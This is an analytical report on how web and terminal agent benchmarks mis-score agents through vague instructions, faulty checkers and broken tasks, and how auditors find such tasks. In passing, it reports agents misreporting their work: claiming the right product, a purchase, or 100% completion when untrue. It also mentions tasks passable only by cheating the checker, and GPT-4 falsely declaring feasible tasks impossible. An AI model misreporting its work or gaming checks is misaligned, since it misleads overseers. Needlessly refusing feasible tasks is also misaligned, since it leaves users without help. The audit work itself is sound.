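An agent with full access to a working website can follow the instruction and still fail, either because the task's author intended a different reading or because the checker is too rigid to accept a right answer.

### Wording in WebVoyager

One WebVoyager task is to book a highly rated hotel near the Louvre, with a pool and free WiFi, for a weekend in March 2024. Taken literally, this means making a reservation, which could involve logging in and paying. Akkil and colleagues point out that tasks worded like this often only require the agent to find a suitable hotel. An agent that names a hotel and stops would then pass, while one that continues to the payment page and reports that it can't go on without a card may fail, even though it followed the instruction more closely.

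The two annotators who reviewed the benchmark found other ambiguous phrases, but the paper doesn't count the tasks affected. One task asks for "innovative and widely recognized" open-source projects, and what counts as widely recognized depends on who is judging. Another asks the agent to search for the latest preprints about quantum computing. Some annotators would pass an agent just for running the search, while others would expect it to pick out a preprint and present it in the answer.

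Akkil and colleagues changed "open now" to "open at 10 a.m." in the locksmith task so that it no longer depends on when the agent runs. They also named a required website in every task. For example, an agent asked for a four-star vegetarian lasagna recipe with zucchini must now find it on Allrecipes, and recipes from other sites fail. Under the original wording, a judge could accept a recipe from any site, which made the task easier for agents that left Allrecipes.

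Most WebVoyager tasks have no complete answer key, so the judge decides which reading of a task counts, and that reading can change from one evaluation to the next. In *AgentOccam*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) saw so much variation between their human graders that they tested their agent only on WebVoyager tasks with a definite, lasting answer. After they also dropped GitHub, which often blocked automated visitors, 129 tasks remained. They acknowledge that the tasks they left out may test more of an agent's skills.

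Akkil and colleagues kept open-ended tasks and wrote guidelines for graders on which answers to accept. With these guidelines and the new wording, their graders agreed 95.9% of the time. This agreement doesn't show that the instructions are now clear to an agent. The revised hotel task uses "find" instead of "book", but it still asks for a "highly-rated" hotel. If the guidelines set a minimum rating, the graders will agree, but the agent will still have to guess the number.

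### Right answers in the wrong format

WebArena stores its answers, so the accepted reading is the same for every agent. However, many of its checkers compare text, so a correct answer can fail because of its wording. Yang and colleagues give the example of a phone number stored as 4125785000, where exact matching rejects "The phone number is 4125785000". In another task, the agent has to post a meeting notice, and the checker looks for "Dec 15th", so a notice that says "December 15th" fails.

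Looser matching can also reject right answers if the stored phrase is too long. Several WebArena tasks involve writing to the shop for a refund, and the checker requires the words "it broke after three days of use". A message saying that the speaker broke after three days of use fails because it doesn't contain "it broke". Checkers can also reject correct web addresses. The shop's headphones page has two addresses with identical content, and the checker accepted only one.

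Zhu and colleagues recommend stating the required format in the instruction, so that agents don't have to guess it. Their own grading of WebArena is inconsistent about whether the benchmark handles different wordings. They give it credit for doing so, on the grounds that answers follow a standard format, but conclude in their case study that exact matching can't cope with alternative expressions. The examples from Yang and colleagues support the case study's conclusion.

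A checker that inspects a website can also fail correct work when the site's code changes. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, since its release. Many of the checkers look for particular elements in a page's HTML. They estimate that the broken tasks lowered one agent's score on the section by 28 percentage points. The 13 tasks make up 28% of the section, so the loss would be that large only if the agent had done all of them correctly.

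In five WebArena tasks, no answer could pass. The agent must give the driving time and the walking time between two places, which the key stores as separate items, such as "driving: 2min" and "walking: 16min". The checker uses a language model to compare the agent's whole answer with each item in turn. An answer with both times, even one copied from the key, counts as only partially correct against each item and scores zero. These tasks are mis-scored, but they look unsolvable in a table of results because every agent fails them.

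### Wrong answers that pass

Checkers also pass answers they should reject. A substring check passes any answer that contains the key, so an agent can pass by copying out the whole page. WebArena's checks don't handle negation, so if the key is "open on Mondays", the answer "the museum is not open on Mondays" could pass.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that string matching inflates WebArena scores by up to 5.2%. The faults they describe all cause checkers to accept wrong answers, so the estimate doesn't measure how many right answers the same checkers reject.

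A language-model judge can match "Dec 15th" to "December 15th", but it may also accept plainly wrong answers. In one WebArena task, the agent must work out how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Logan Airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge passed it. The judge also passes an empty reply when the reference answer is "N/A".

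Giving the judge a record of the whole run doesn't always help, because the record includes the agent's account of what it did. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had chosen the right one, and the judge believed it. Another agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge reported a purchase.

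How a team corrects its automatic judge's mistakes can also bias the score. Akkil and colleagues note that Browser Use checked by hand only the WebVoyager runs that its judge had marked as failed or unknown. This review can correct false failures but not false passes, so it can only raise the score.

### How often checkers and experts disagree

Lù and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They collected 1,302 runs on five web benchmarks, including WebArena, using agents built on four language models. Six experts reviewed the screenshots and actions and judged whether each run had succeeded.

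The benchmarks' official checkers passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. Of the runs the checkers passed, 83.8% were real successes. The checkers therefore recorded about two thirds as many successes as the experts. The study's 12 language-model judges missed fewer successes, but at least 30% of the runs that each judge passed were failures.

The success rates on the WebArena tasks show how much this matters for comparisons:

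| Model | Experts | Official checkers | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The official checkers score Claude 24 points lower than the experts do but Qwen only 4 points lower, so adding a fixed correction to every score wouldn't work. The official checkers and the GPT-4o judge also both rank Qwen above GPT-4o, while the experts place it 9 points below. The official checkers may lower some models' scores more because those models answer in full sentences more often and lose more points to exact matching, but the study doesn't test this.

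The gap on the full benchmark could be larger or smaller, because Lù and colleagues took at most eight tasks for each combination of website and checking method, which gave their sample a different mix of checkers from WebArena as a whole. The experts can also make mistakes. When a second annotator labelled GPT-4o's WebArena runs, the two agreed on 89.3%. That leaves far too little disagreement to explain why the checker rejects almost half of the successful runs.

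### The email that agents should leave unsent

Some WebArena checkers work as intended, but their designers' reading of the task isn't the obvious one. In one group of tasks, the agent must "draft an email to the shop owner via their contact us function" to ask for a coupon. The checker looks for the text in the contact form. Submitting the form clears the field, so the run fails. Yang and colleagues write that every capable agent they tested would submit the email unless its prompt told it not to.

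The designers have a case, since a draft is by definition unsent, and an agent that isn't sure should perhaps avoid sending messages in someone's name. But a contact form can't save a draft. Text left in it is useful only if the user is at the same browser, ready to submit it, and the instruction doesn't mention that.

An agent called SteP does well on these tasks because its prompt, which includes strategies written for WebArena, tells it not to click the submit button. When Yang and colleagues added SteP's strategies to their own agent, its success rate on the shopping site rose from 40.6% to 46.5%, although its overall score fell by two points. They don't say how much of the rise came from the email tasks. Any gain from those tasks reflects knowledge of the benchmark's checkers, which would be of little use on another website.

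Experience with one benchmark can be misleading on the next. In WebVoyager, an agent told to "book a hotel" is often expected only to find one and stop, but in the cereal task, an agent told to "buy" fails if it stops at the cart.

Other tasks are vague but still informative, because a careful agent is more likely to arrive at the designers' choice, even if that choice may be debatable. Some WebArena tasks require agents to post in the most appropriate section of its forum, which Yang and colleagues consider very subjective. Their agent still did better on these tasks after they added a second model call to choose between several possible actions at each step. The original agent tended to settle for a poor choice from the first list it saw, whereas the new version searched the forum more thoroughly.

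### What happens when information is missing

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compares clear and vague versions of the same task to measure how much vagueness affects scores, which the audits of WebVoyager and WebArena don't do. It adapts 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harness-Bench. The agents work with files and software tools rather than websites, for example to set directory permissions, transcribe audio or produce a report from access logs.

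Each task has one complete version and six underspecified ones. In each of the six, one kind of information is either ambiguous or missing: the goal (what to produce), the context (which data and systems to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do). In one task, for example, the complete version asks for a line count of a file, the version with an ambiguous goal asks for a suitable summary, and the version with no goal only names the file.

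The same checker tests every version against the original task. It measures completion (whether the agent produced the required result) and compliance (whether it kept to all the original constraints), and success requires both. Huang and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses, three times on every version, for 20,160 runs in total.

| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | Tokens per run |
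|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

Without a clear goal, agents mostly failed to produce the right result. Unclear context also reduced completion and made agents use the most tokens, perhaps because they had to find and compare possible data sources. Without the constraints, agents finished as often as before but broke rules they hadn't been told about, and none of those runs counted as a success.

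The environments include tools that reach protected data, and the checker enforces a ban on using them that is no longer in the instruction, so the zero doesn't measure the agents' ability. Huang and colleagues deliberately built what this report calls underspecified tasks and measured how far the scores fell. The order of the models also changed. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on the complete versions, but came fourth and fifth out of five on the average of the other six.

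Agents could ask for the missing information, but nobody replied. Huang and colleagues estimated how much a reply would have helped by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked with that agent's average result on the complete version of the task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% where the constraints were missing. Agents seldom asked about constraints, presumably because they had no reason to suspect that any existed. The estimates assume that a reply would supply all the missing information.

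The general pattern probably applies to browsing too, since an agent that doesn't know what to produce will struggle with any set of tools. The size of the drops probably won't carry over, because Huang and colleagues deliberately removed essential information and supplied tools that led to wrong results, whereas a vague term like "highly rated" leaves most of a hotel search clearly specified. The constraint results are least relevant to WebVoyager, where most tasks ask for information. They are closer to WebArena's email tasks, where an agent fails if it presses submit, even though the task doesn't tell it not to.

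### Whether vague instructions are a fair test

One defence of ambiguous tasks is that real people are vague. Someone who wants a "nice hotel" rarely specifies a minimum rating, and a good assistant should work out what they mean. If benchmark designers removed every unclear phrase, they would no longer be testing this ability.

To build the *RealWebAssist* benchmark, Ye, Shi and colleagues asked ten people to carry out open-ended tasks, such as buying an outfit for a formal event, by speaking to an experimenter who operated the computer. The sessions produced 1,885 instructions on 66 websites. Many instructions, such as "go back and select the one to the right", make sense only with the current page and the earlier steps. The agent receives the page and those steps along with the instruction, and has to show where to click.

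Ambiguous instructions are a fair test here because the agent usually has the information it needs to resolve them, even though it works from stored screenshots and can't ask questions. The accepted clicks also reflect what a real user wanted. If the experimenter misunderstood an instruction, the annotators marked the action the user had intended, and if several clicks would work, they marked them all. Three annotators checked every instruction until they agreed completely.

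WebVoyager's hotel task gives the agent no user to ask, and no earlier conversation or page that explains what "book" means, so choosing the wrong reading doesn't show that the agent is bad at understanding people. The email tasks are also ambiguous, and *WebCanvas* discarded some Mind2Web tasks for the same reason. Ye and colleagues are therefore too generous when they describe the instructions in WebArena and Mind2Web, in contrast to their own, as clear and unambiguous.

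If the context doesn't settle the meaning, a benchmark can still treat the agent fairly by letting it ask. Huang and colleagues mention one called LHAW, which gives agents a tool for asking the user questions. WebArena has no such action, so a reply like "Do you want me to send this?" would count as a wrong answer. The other option is to accept every reasonable reading. A hotel with a rating of 8.7 could pass, for instance, particularly if the agent said what it had taken "highly rated" to mean. The defence fails for tasks that don't let the agent ask and accept only one reading without saying which.

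For borderline cases such as the email draft, designers could give the instruction to several people who haven't seen the answer key. If nearly all of them left the form unsent, it would be reasonable to expect the same of an agent. If half of them pressed submit, the designers should reword the instruction or change the checker to accept both outcomes.

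## Finding broken tasks by reviewing failed runs

Few benchmark designers have time to test every instruction on several people, so many broken tasks are found only later, when somebody investigates why agents keep failing them. The natural place to start is the all-fail pool, the tasks that every tested agent failed. It contains all the unsolvable tasks, except any where the checker accepted a wrong answer, and many of the underspecified and mis-scored ones. It also contains the hardest sound tasks.

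### Steps of a review

A full review goes like this:

1. Run several agents, with different models and different harnesses, on every task.
2. Collect the tasks that all of them failed.
3. Read each failed run alongside the instruction, the answer key and the checker's rule.
4. Assign a cause, such as an agent error, a vague instruction, missing content, an access block, a wrong key or a faulty checker.
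5. Have a person attempt the task with the agent's tools, account and network.
6. Have a second reviewer judge the same evidence without seeing the first verdict, and settle disagreements from the recordings.

None of the audits discussed below combines all six steps. If an audit runs all its agents in the same harness, a fault in the harness looks like a fault in the task. Han's first agent misplaced every click, so three different models in that harness would all have missed the same button. The person in step 5 needs to use the agent's tools because someone with an ordinary browser can drag, hover and solve CAPTCHAs, which the agent's tools may not allow.

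Reviewers also need a rule for conflicting evidence, because an agent may write that it saved a form when the site shows no change. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) ranks the state of the website first, followed by the screenshots before and after each action, the record of whether the action worked, and the final answer. The agent's notes come last and never override the rest.

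### Signs in the recordings

Certain patterns suggest that a task is broken, but each has an innocent explanation as well.

| Pattern in the runs | Possible fault in the task | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents give the same answer, which differs from the key | Wrong or outdated key | A shared mistake, such as reading only the top of a list |
| Every agent stops at the same page | Missing content or an access block | A control that is hard to operate, or a fault in a shared harness |
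| Agents give different but sensible answers | Vague instruction | The agents overlooked a condition |
| The answer contains the key plus extra words | Checker that demands an exact match | The instruction asked for the bare answer |
| The agent reports success but the run fails | Checker that misses the change | The agent never pressed "save" |
| The agent searches until its steps run out | The item doesn't exist | The agent is going in circles on a sound task |

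Similar wrong answers from several agents can misleadingly suggest that the answer key is wrong. In one task from *AppSim-Bench*, a benchmark of simulated mobile apps (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent must find the three most expensive items in a long shopping cart and add up their prices. The key is 3118.98, and none of the 19 agents got it. Their answers clustered at a few totals, such as 1698.98, 1848.98 and 2868.98. Every total they reported was too low, which is what happens when an agent stops scrolling before the end of the cart. A reviewer can check the key by scrolling to the end and adding up the three highest prices.

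An agent's report of success is also weak evidence. Gan and colleagues examined 102 failed runs, and in seven of them the agent had written in its notes that the task was 100% complete. The reviewers could check 40 of the runs that had used up all their steps, and none had met every requirement.

### WebArena's all-fail pool

While preparing WebChoreArena, Miyai and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all in the BrowserGym harness, on the 684 WebArena tasks that don't use the map. All three agents failed the same 229 tasks. The researchers reviewed these themselves and judged about 134 to be faulty, 75 because of annotation errors and 59 because of checker problems. They judged the other 95 to be sound.

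The annotation errors include ambiguous instructions as well as wrong answer keys. They affect every part of the benchmark: 21 tasks on the shop's administration pages, 19 on the code-sharing site, 15 in the shop, 12 on the forum and 8 that span several sites. In one WebArena task, the agent must buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The answer key marks the task as impossible, on the grounds that the site doesn't sort by rating and the category has too many products. An agent found a product with a 100% rating and bought it, and the checker failed the run. Many of the checker problems occur because the checker requires an exact match but the agent isn't told to give only the answer.

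These counts can be used to work out how suspicious an all-fail task should look. Let b be the share of all tasks that are broken, and q the chance that every agent fails a sound task. If every agent fails every broken task, Bayes' theorem gives

P(broken | all fail) = b / (b + (1 − b)q).

For WebArena, b = 134/684, or 19.6%, and q = 95/550, or 17.3%, because 550 tasks remain after subtracting the 134. The result is

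0.196 / (0.196 + 0.804 × 0.173) = 58.5%.

This is the same as dividing 134 by 229, so the formula doesn't confirm the count. But it can show how the broken share of the pool would change with other agents or another benchmark. If better agents cut q in half, the share would rise to 74%, because they would solve many of the hard tasks and leave the broken ones. If only 5% of a benchmark's tasks were broken and q stayed at 17.3%, the share would be 23%. An all-fail task is therefore much more likely to be broken if it comes from a carelessly built benchmark or if the agents are strong.

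If the 134 verdicts are right, b is a lower bound, because the review didn't cover the other 455 tasks, each of which at least one agent passed. Some of these may be underspecified tasks where an agent happened to choose the accepted interpretation, or tasks whose checker passed a wrong answer. If 5% of the 455 were broken, that would add 23 tasks and raise b to 23%. The 58.5% would stay the same, because it describes only the pool.

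The count of 134 could also be too high. Miyai and colleagues were building a replacement for WebArena, so they had some reason to find fault with it, and they don't report a second, independent review. But their examples are convincing, and Yang and colleagues had already documented some of the same errors. If the count is about right, a perfect agent would score only around 80%.

Software benchmarks show a similar concentration of faults. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of that benchmark's coding problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Unlike the review by Miyai and colleagues, the audit could include problems that models sometimes solved, so it could catch some of the broken tasks that an all-fail review misses.

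### The WebArena-Lite audit

The October 2026 audit by Gan and colleagues covers 165 WebArena-Lite tasks. GPT-5.5 attempted each task once in each of four settings that combined a limit of 15 or 25 steps with the presence or absence of written guidance on how to do similar tasks. Reviewers then checked, one at a time, the runs that the official checker had failed, whether or not other agents had passed the task.

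| Setting | Passed by the checker | Successes after review | False failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 9 |
| 15 steps, with guidance | 49 | 61 | 12 |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| 25 steps, with guidance | 51 | 63 | 12 |

The reviewers found 47 false failures among 468 failed runs, or about one in ten. By the checker's count, the unguided agent completed six fewer tasks with a 25-step limit than with a 15-step limit. After the review, the difference was one task, so the apparent harm from the longer limit came almost entirely from the checker's errors.

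Reviewers changed a verdict only when the site or the final answer showed that the agent had met the request. They accepted equivalent formats, harmless extra text, and lists in any order if the instruction hadn't specified one. They rejected half-completed forms and answers that no page supported. In one run, the agent entered the right dates for a February sales report but never ran it, so the run remained a failure.

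These strict rules may partly explain why the official checker missed only 20% of the confirmed successes here, compared with 44% in the study by Lù and colleagues, although the tasks and models also differ.

Reviewers labelled the "first consequential error" in each of the 102 failures that remained in the best setting, defined as the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that substantially reduced the agent's chance of finishing in its remaining steps.

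| Main cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Scrolling up and down without learning anything new | 32 |
| Running out of steps before reaching the right page | 13 |
| Answering before finding the evidence | 13 |
| Invalid action format | 9 |
| Incomplete form or edit | 8 |
| Repeating the same action | 7 |
| Choosing a wrong value or item | 6 |
| Other | 14 |

The audit is good evidence about false failures, but it reveals little about how many of the 102 tasks were unsolvable or underspecified. Nearly all of the reviewers' 16 labels describe something the agent did wrong. One covers correct answers that the checker rejected because of their form, but none covers a missing page, a vague instruction or a wrong answer key. An agent that scrolls up and down looking for something the site doesn't contain would probably count as one of the 32.

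It is also hard to judge how consistent the labels are. Reviewers sent unclear cases to a second person, but the paper doesn't report how often two reviewers agreed.

### One success and many failures

Even a long series of failures can't prove that a task is impossible. If an agent completes a task in 1% of its runs, and the runs are independent, it still has about a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰). BestHub's *Decoding Anthropic’s Agent Evaluation Methodology* gives the rule of thumb that a task with no passes in 100 runs is probably broken. That is a sensible reason to review the task, but statistically it only makes a success rate above about 3% unlikely for that agent. A better agent might still complete the task if, for example, the first one failed every time because it never opened a certain menu.

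A single successful run proves that a task is solvable, but only if the agent used the website to complete it and the grader was right to pass it. If an agent names airports from memory, its answer doesn't show that they can be found using the map.

To prove that a task is impossible, an auditor has to examine the task itself rather than count failed runs. For WebArena's five tasks about driving and walking times, reading the checker is enough. A removed page or a missing action can also be proof if there is no other way to get the answer.

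### Reference solutions

To show that a task can be completed, designers can supply a reference solution, a stored procedure meant to complete it. Running it tests the site and the checker together, without depending on an agent's skill. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, requires a reference solution for every task. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) used these solutions to sort 125 tasks, out of 639 with scores, that no agent had legitimately passed.

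They applied a series of tests in a fixed order, and each task went into the first category that fitted:

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| The only way to pass is to cheat the checker | 4 |
| The reference solution passed every time it ran | 78 |
| Too little evidence to decide | 21 |

The researchers call the 78 tasks "certified-unsolved candidates". In one of them, agents failed all 33 attempts but the reference solution passed, so the task appears hard. Another task also has a score of 0% but failed the screen, and all 18 of its attempts broke down for technical reasons before the agent had done any real work.

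The benchmark's records include reference solutions, runs that submit nothing and should fail, and runs where an agent tries to pass by any means. The empty submissions reveal the most obvious false passes, and the cheating runs help find subtler ones.

By this count, 26 of the 125 tasks (21%) are faulty, or 47 (38%) if all the undecided ones are too. Both figures are well below the 58.5% for WebArena. The difference may arise because Terminal-Bench requires reference solutions, but the reviewers also applied different tests. A reference solution can pass even when the instruction is vague or the checker accepts only one of several valid methods, so some of the 78 certified tasks could still be broken. The researchers acknowledge this and note that 53 of the 78 certificates are based on a single run of the reference solution. Some of the sorting also depends on AI judges, whose majority verdict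 matched the researchers' own labels on 41 of 53 disputed runs.

Reference solutions are less common for websites. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) provides something close to them for 7,400 tasks on 149 artificial copies of real sites. A short program carries out each task, and the result it returns is used as the correct answer. For a question about the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio, the program searches the listings, sorts them by price and stores the first result.

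Four graduate students tested a small sample of these tasks. They found that 90% could be carried out as described, but the checker gave correct verdicts for only 76%. Resetting a site often filled it with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched. Rerunning the program reveals this fault, but it doesn't reveal a broken search page, because the program queries the site's data directly. Search worked on only 81% of the copied sites the students tested. A reference solution for a web task should therefore use the browser, with the same actions as the agent.

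### Unsolved tasks on simulated apps

AppSim-Bench has 159 tasks (29% of its 557) that all 19 agents failed, a larger pool than Terminal-Bench's. Feng and colleagues, who designed AppSim-Bench, interpret its pool very differently. After examining the tasks, they attributed the failures to three weaknesses in the agents: losing track during long procedures, deciding before gathering all the information, and making mistakes in chains of calculations. The shopping cart task combines the last two.

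Several facts make this explanation plausible. The apps are simulations with fixed data, so content can't disappear and sites can't block the agent. Before the benchmark's release, reviewers made both correct attempts and deliberate failures, and found none that the checker scored wrongly. Every agent also did worse on longer tasks. The best score was 59% on tasks that take a person five steps or fewer, and 33% on tasks that take at least 11.

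But longer tasks also have more places where something can be broken, so a benchmark with broken tasks would show this pattern too. Feng and colleagues don't report how many of the 159 tasks fall under each weakness, or whether a person completed each task in the final version of the apps. They acknowledge that they haven't measured how many bugs remain. Most of the tasks are probably sound, given how thoroughly the reviewers tested the apps, but a successful human run on each one would be much stronger evidence of that than an explanation of why agents failed.

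### Tasks that people carry out first

Designers can obtain those human runs before any agent attempts the benchmark. In *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), twelve computer science students carried out every candidate task on the live web before the team tested the tasks with agents. The students rejected tasks that turned out to be infeasible. The researchers had already removed sites that require a login or block automated visitors, which left 108 of 139 sites. CAP's 420 tasks each involve several websites. One task is to find science fiction films on IMDb, their reviews on Letterboxd, related novels on Goodreads, research papers, and long videos about two of the films.

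The same twelve students later served as the human baseline, with an hour for each task. They fully completed only 10% of the tasks, and the best agent completed 8%. The students' low score is consistent with the earlier check, which required only that a task be feasible. In the baseline, an answer had to meet every item on a detailed checklist, and the students usually failed by leaving out a single requirement.

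The earlier runs therefore show that people could carry out the steps on those websites, but not that anyone produced an answer the checker would pass. Designers could test the instruction, the site and the final checker together by admitting a task only after a person's answer has passed. On live sites, such a result soon goes out of date, so Xu and colleagues left only about a week between preparing each task and evaluating agents on it.

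As on WebArena, people's failures on WebChoreArena don't show that its tasks are broken. Eight students completed 50.2% of a sample, and Miyai and colleagues attribute their errors to miscounting and missing instructions during tedious work. On the shop's administration pages, GPT-5 scored 61.4% and the students 46.7%. So at least some of the tasks that people fail must be solvable, unless the checker accepted wrong answers.

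Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026) checked the tasks in *SentinelBench* using both human attempts and repeated agent runs. The 100 tasks, on ten artificial websites, require an agent to wait for an event, such as a new job advert, and then respond. Automatic checks first confirmed, for example, that when an agent only has to watch for an event, it fails if it stops before the event and passes if it stops afterwards. The researchers then read every instruction and tried most of the tasks in a browser. They also ran the whole benchmark several times and used Claude Code, a coding agent, to search the logs for failures that weren't the tested agent's fault.

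The researchers found a fault in a task that asked the agent to alert the user to any message about problems with a site's payment system. Some unrelated messages mentioned errors on the checkout page, which an agent could reasonably take for a payment problem, so the researchers replaced them. They also found that an artificial search site didn't display properly when a search had no results. This fault appears only after an unsuccessful search, so a person who goes straight to the right page would never see it.

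The researchers repeated this process until they found few or no new problems in new runs. They expect the remaining errors to lie on routes that their agents and testers didn't take. A later agent with a different approach could run into these errors, so it makes sense to repeat the log review whenever a very different agent is tested on the benchmark.

### Patterns across agents

Statistics can help find broken tasks among those that at least one agent passes. This requires only a table showing which agents passed which tasks. On a sound task, agents with high overall scores should pass more often than agents with low ones. If the strong agents fail and the weak ones pass, the task is worth checking. This could happen with the question about the 100 metres world record, for instance, if weak agents answered from memory and matched an outdated answer key.

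Item response theory, a method from educational testing, turns this idea into a model. One common version is

P(pass) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β))).

Here θ is the agent's ability, β is the task's difficulty, a measures how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones, c is the chance of passing by luck, and d is the highest pass rate any agent could reach. A task is suspicious if a is close to zero or negative, or if d is well below 1.

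When every agent failed a task, however, reviewers can't use the model to tell whether β is very high or d is zero, because a very hard task and an impossible one produce the same results. On AppSim-Bench, the method could be informative for the 396 tasks that some agents passed and others failed, but not for the 159 that nobody solved. The method also needs many agents. With only three, as in the WebArena review, a pass by the weakest agent alone could easily be luck.

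Lue Chee Lip and colleagues mention several recent studies that audit benchmarks this way, including coding benchmarks for agents. They object that the method evaluates tasks using the same results that determine the scores. If most agents share a weakness, it will appear in the model as a property of the task. Statistical flags therefore work best for choosing which runs to read, particularly among tasks that an all-fail review would skip.

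### Errors among the passes

A review that covers only failures can find false failures but not false passes, so its corrections can only raise the score. Browser Use's review of WebVoyager runs and the WebArena-Lite audit both have this bias. In the audit's best setting, the reviewers added 12 successes to the checker's 51, which they didn't examine, for a total of 63. If only 83.8% of the 51 were real, as Lù and colleagues found for official checkers, about eight would be false and the true total would be around 55, closer to the checker's count than to the reviewed one. This is a rough estimate because the 83.8% comes from other agents and a mixture of benchmarks.

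Xu and colleagues checked both passes and failures when they tested CAP's automatic judge. A person and the judge each graded 100 answers and disagreed on four, all of which the judge passed and the person rejected. A review of only the judge's 83 failures would have missed these errors, which made up nearly a quarter of its 17 passes.

Broken tasks can have high pass rates too. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues looked at 555 tasks that were proposed for Terminal-Bench but never added to it. Agents passed an average of 17% of the time on tasks rejected mainly for a vague instruction, and 41% of the time on tasks rejected mainly because the checker was easy to cheat. Reviewing only the tasks that every agent failed would miss most of the second group.

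Reviewers can correct the bias by applying the same rules to a random sample of passes. Even a small sample can show that a score corrected only for false failures is too high. If 8 of 50 sampled passes were false, the share of false passes overall would probably lie between 8% and 29%.

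## Tasks that are impossible on purpose and agents that report impossibility

Some benchmarks deliberately include impossible requests. People ask for things a website can't provide, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and a useful agent should tell them so instead of inventing an answer or clicking until its steps run out. Zhou and colleagues included such tasks in WebArena, taking the idea from question-answering research, where some test questions can't be answered from the text provided.

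Tasks that are impossible on purpose still count as solvable, because the correct response is to report that they can't be done. But the checker then has to distinguish agents that correctly judged the task impossible from agents that gave up.

### WebArena's "N/A" tasks

WebArena's impossible tasks require information the site doesn't have, an action the user's account doesn't permit, or a feature the site lacks. The expected answer to each is "N/A", and the standard prompt instructs the agent to give this answer if it believes the task is impossible.

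Zhou and colleagues ran two models with and without the hint. They published percentages, which imply that 36 of the 812 tasks are impossible requests and give these counts:

| Model | Hint | Feasible tasks passed (of 776) | Impossible requests passed (of 36) | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 67 | 28 | 95 (11.7%) |
| GPT-4 | No | 101 | 16 | 117 (14.4%) |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 50 | 21 | 71 (8.7%) |
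| GPT-3.5 | No | 47 | 3 | 50 (6.2%) |

GPT-4 called 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible, mainly because of the hint. It made about 426 wrong reports of impossibility and 28 right ones, so only about 6% were justified. Some of the 426 tasks were probably broken, but the later review by Miyai and colleagues found far too few broken tasks to explain most of the wrong reports.

The hint also narrowed GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 from 67 tasks to 24. Nearly all of GPT-3.5's gain from the hint came from impossible requests. The students who tested WebArena got every impossible request right, although, judging by the percentages, their sample contained only seven.

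The 54.9% figure is for a 2023 model, and newer agents often have more careful instructions. In *CURA* (2026), which covers agents that operate a desktop computer, a planning model can flag a task as possibly infeasible and give a reason. It must still write a plan, and a second model confirms that the task is infeasible only if the attempt fails. This guards against GPT-4's mistake but adds steps. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) uses a prompt closer to WebArena's hint, with an instruction for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to output a fixed "infeasible" marker when a fundamental barrier prevents completion.

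Agents also make the opposite mistake and carry on with impossible requests. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reviewed failures on existing benchmarks and identified six situations in which agents tend to act on things, such as buttons, that aren't there. In one, the goal sounds reasonable but the website or computer can't fulfil it. To study these situations, they froze each run just before the critical decision, asked a model for the next action, and had another model judge it.

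### What a single answer hides

If a request is impossible, an agent that answers "N/A" passes whether it checked every page or gave up. *LoWAgent* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) has websites in five languages and still uses "N/A" as the correct response to impossible requests in all of them. Some of its tasks show the agent a picture of an item that the site doesn't have. Its online shop has 2,565 products, so establishing that one is missing could take a long search, but an agent that answers "N/A" after looking at one page gets the same score.

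Zhu and colleagues note that an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of WebArena's tasks, because the judge accepts an empty reply in place of "N/A". That is almost a third of GPT-4's best score in 2023.

The clearest case is τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can change records in a company's database. The checker compares the final database with the expected one and, for some tasks, looks for certain text in the agent's replies.

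In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking and refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, and the checker requires no particular text. An agent can therefore pass without looking up the booking or answering the customer.

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 6% of the retail tasks. An agent using GPT-4o completed 35% of the airline tasks, which is fewer than the do-nothing agent passed.

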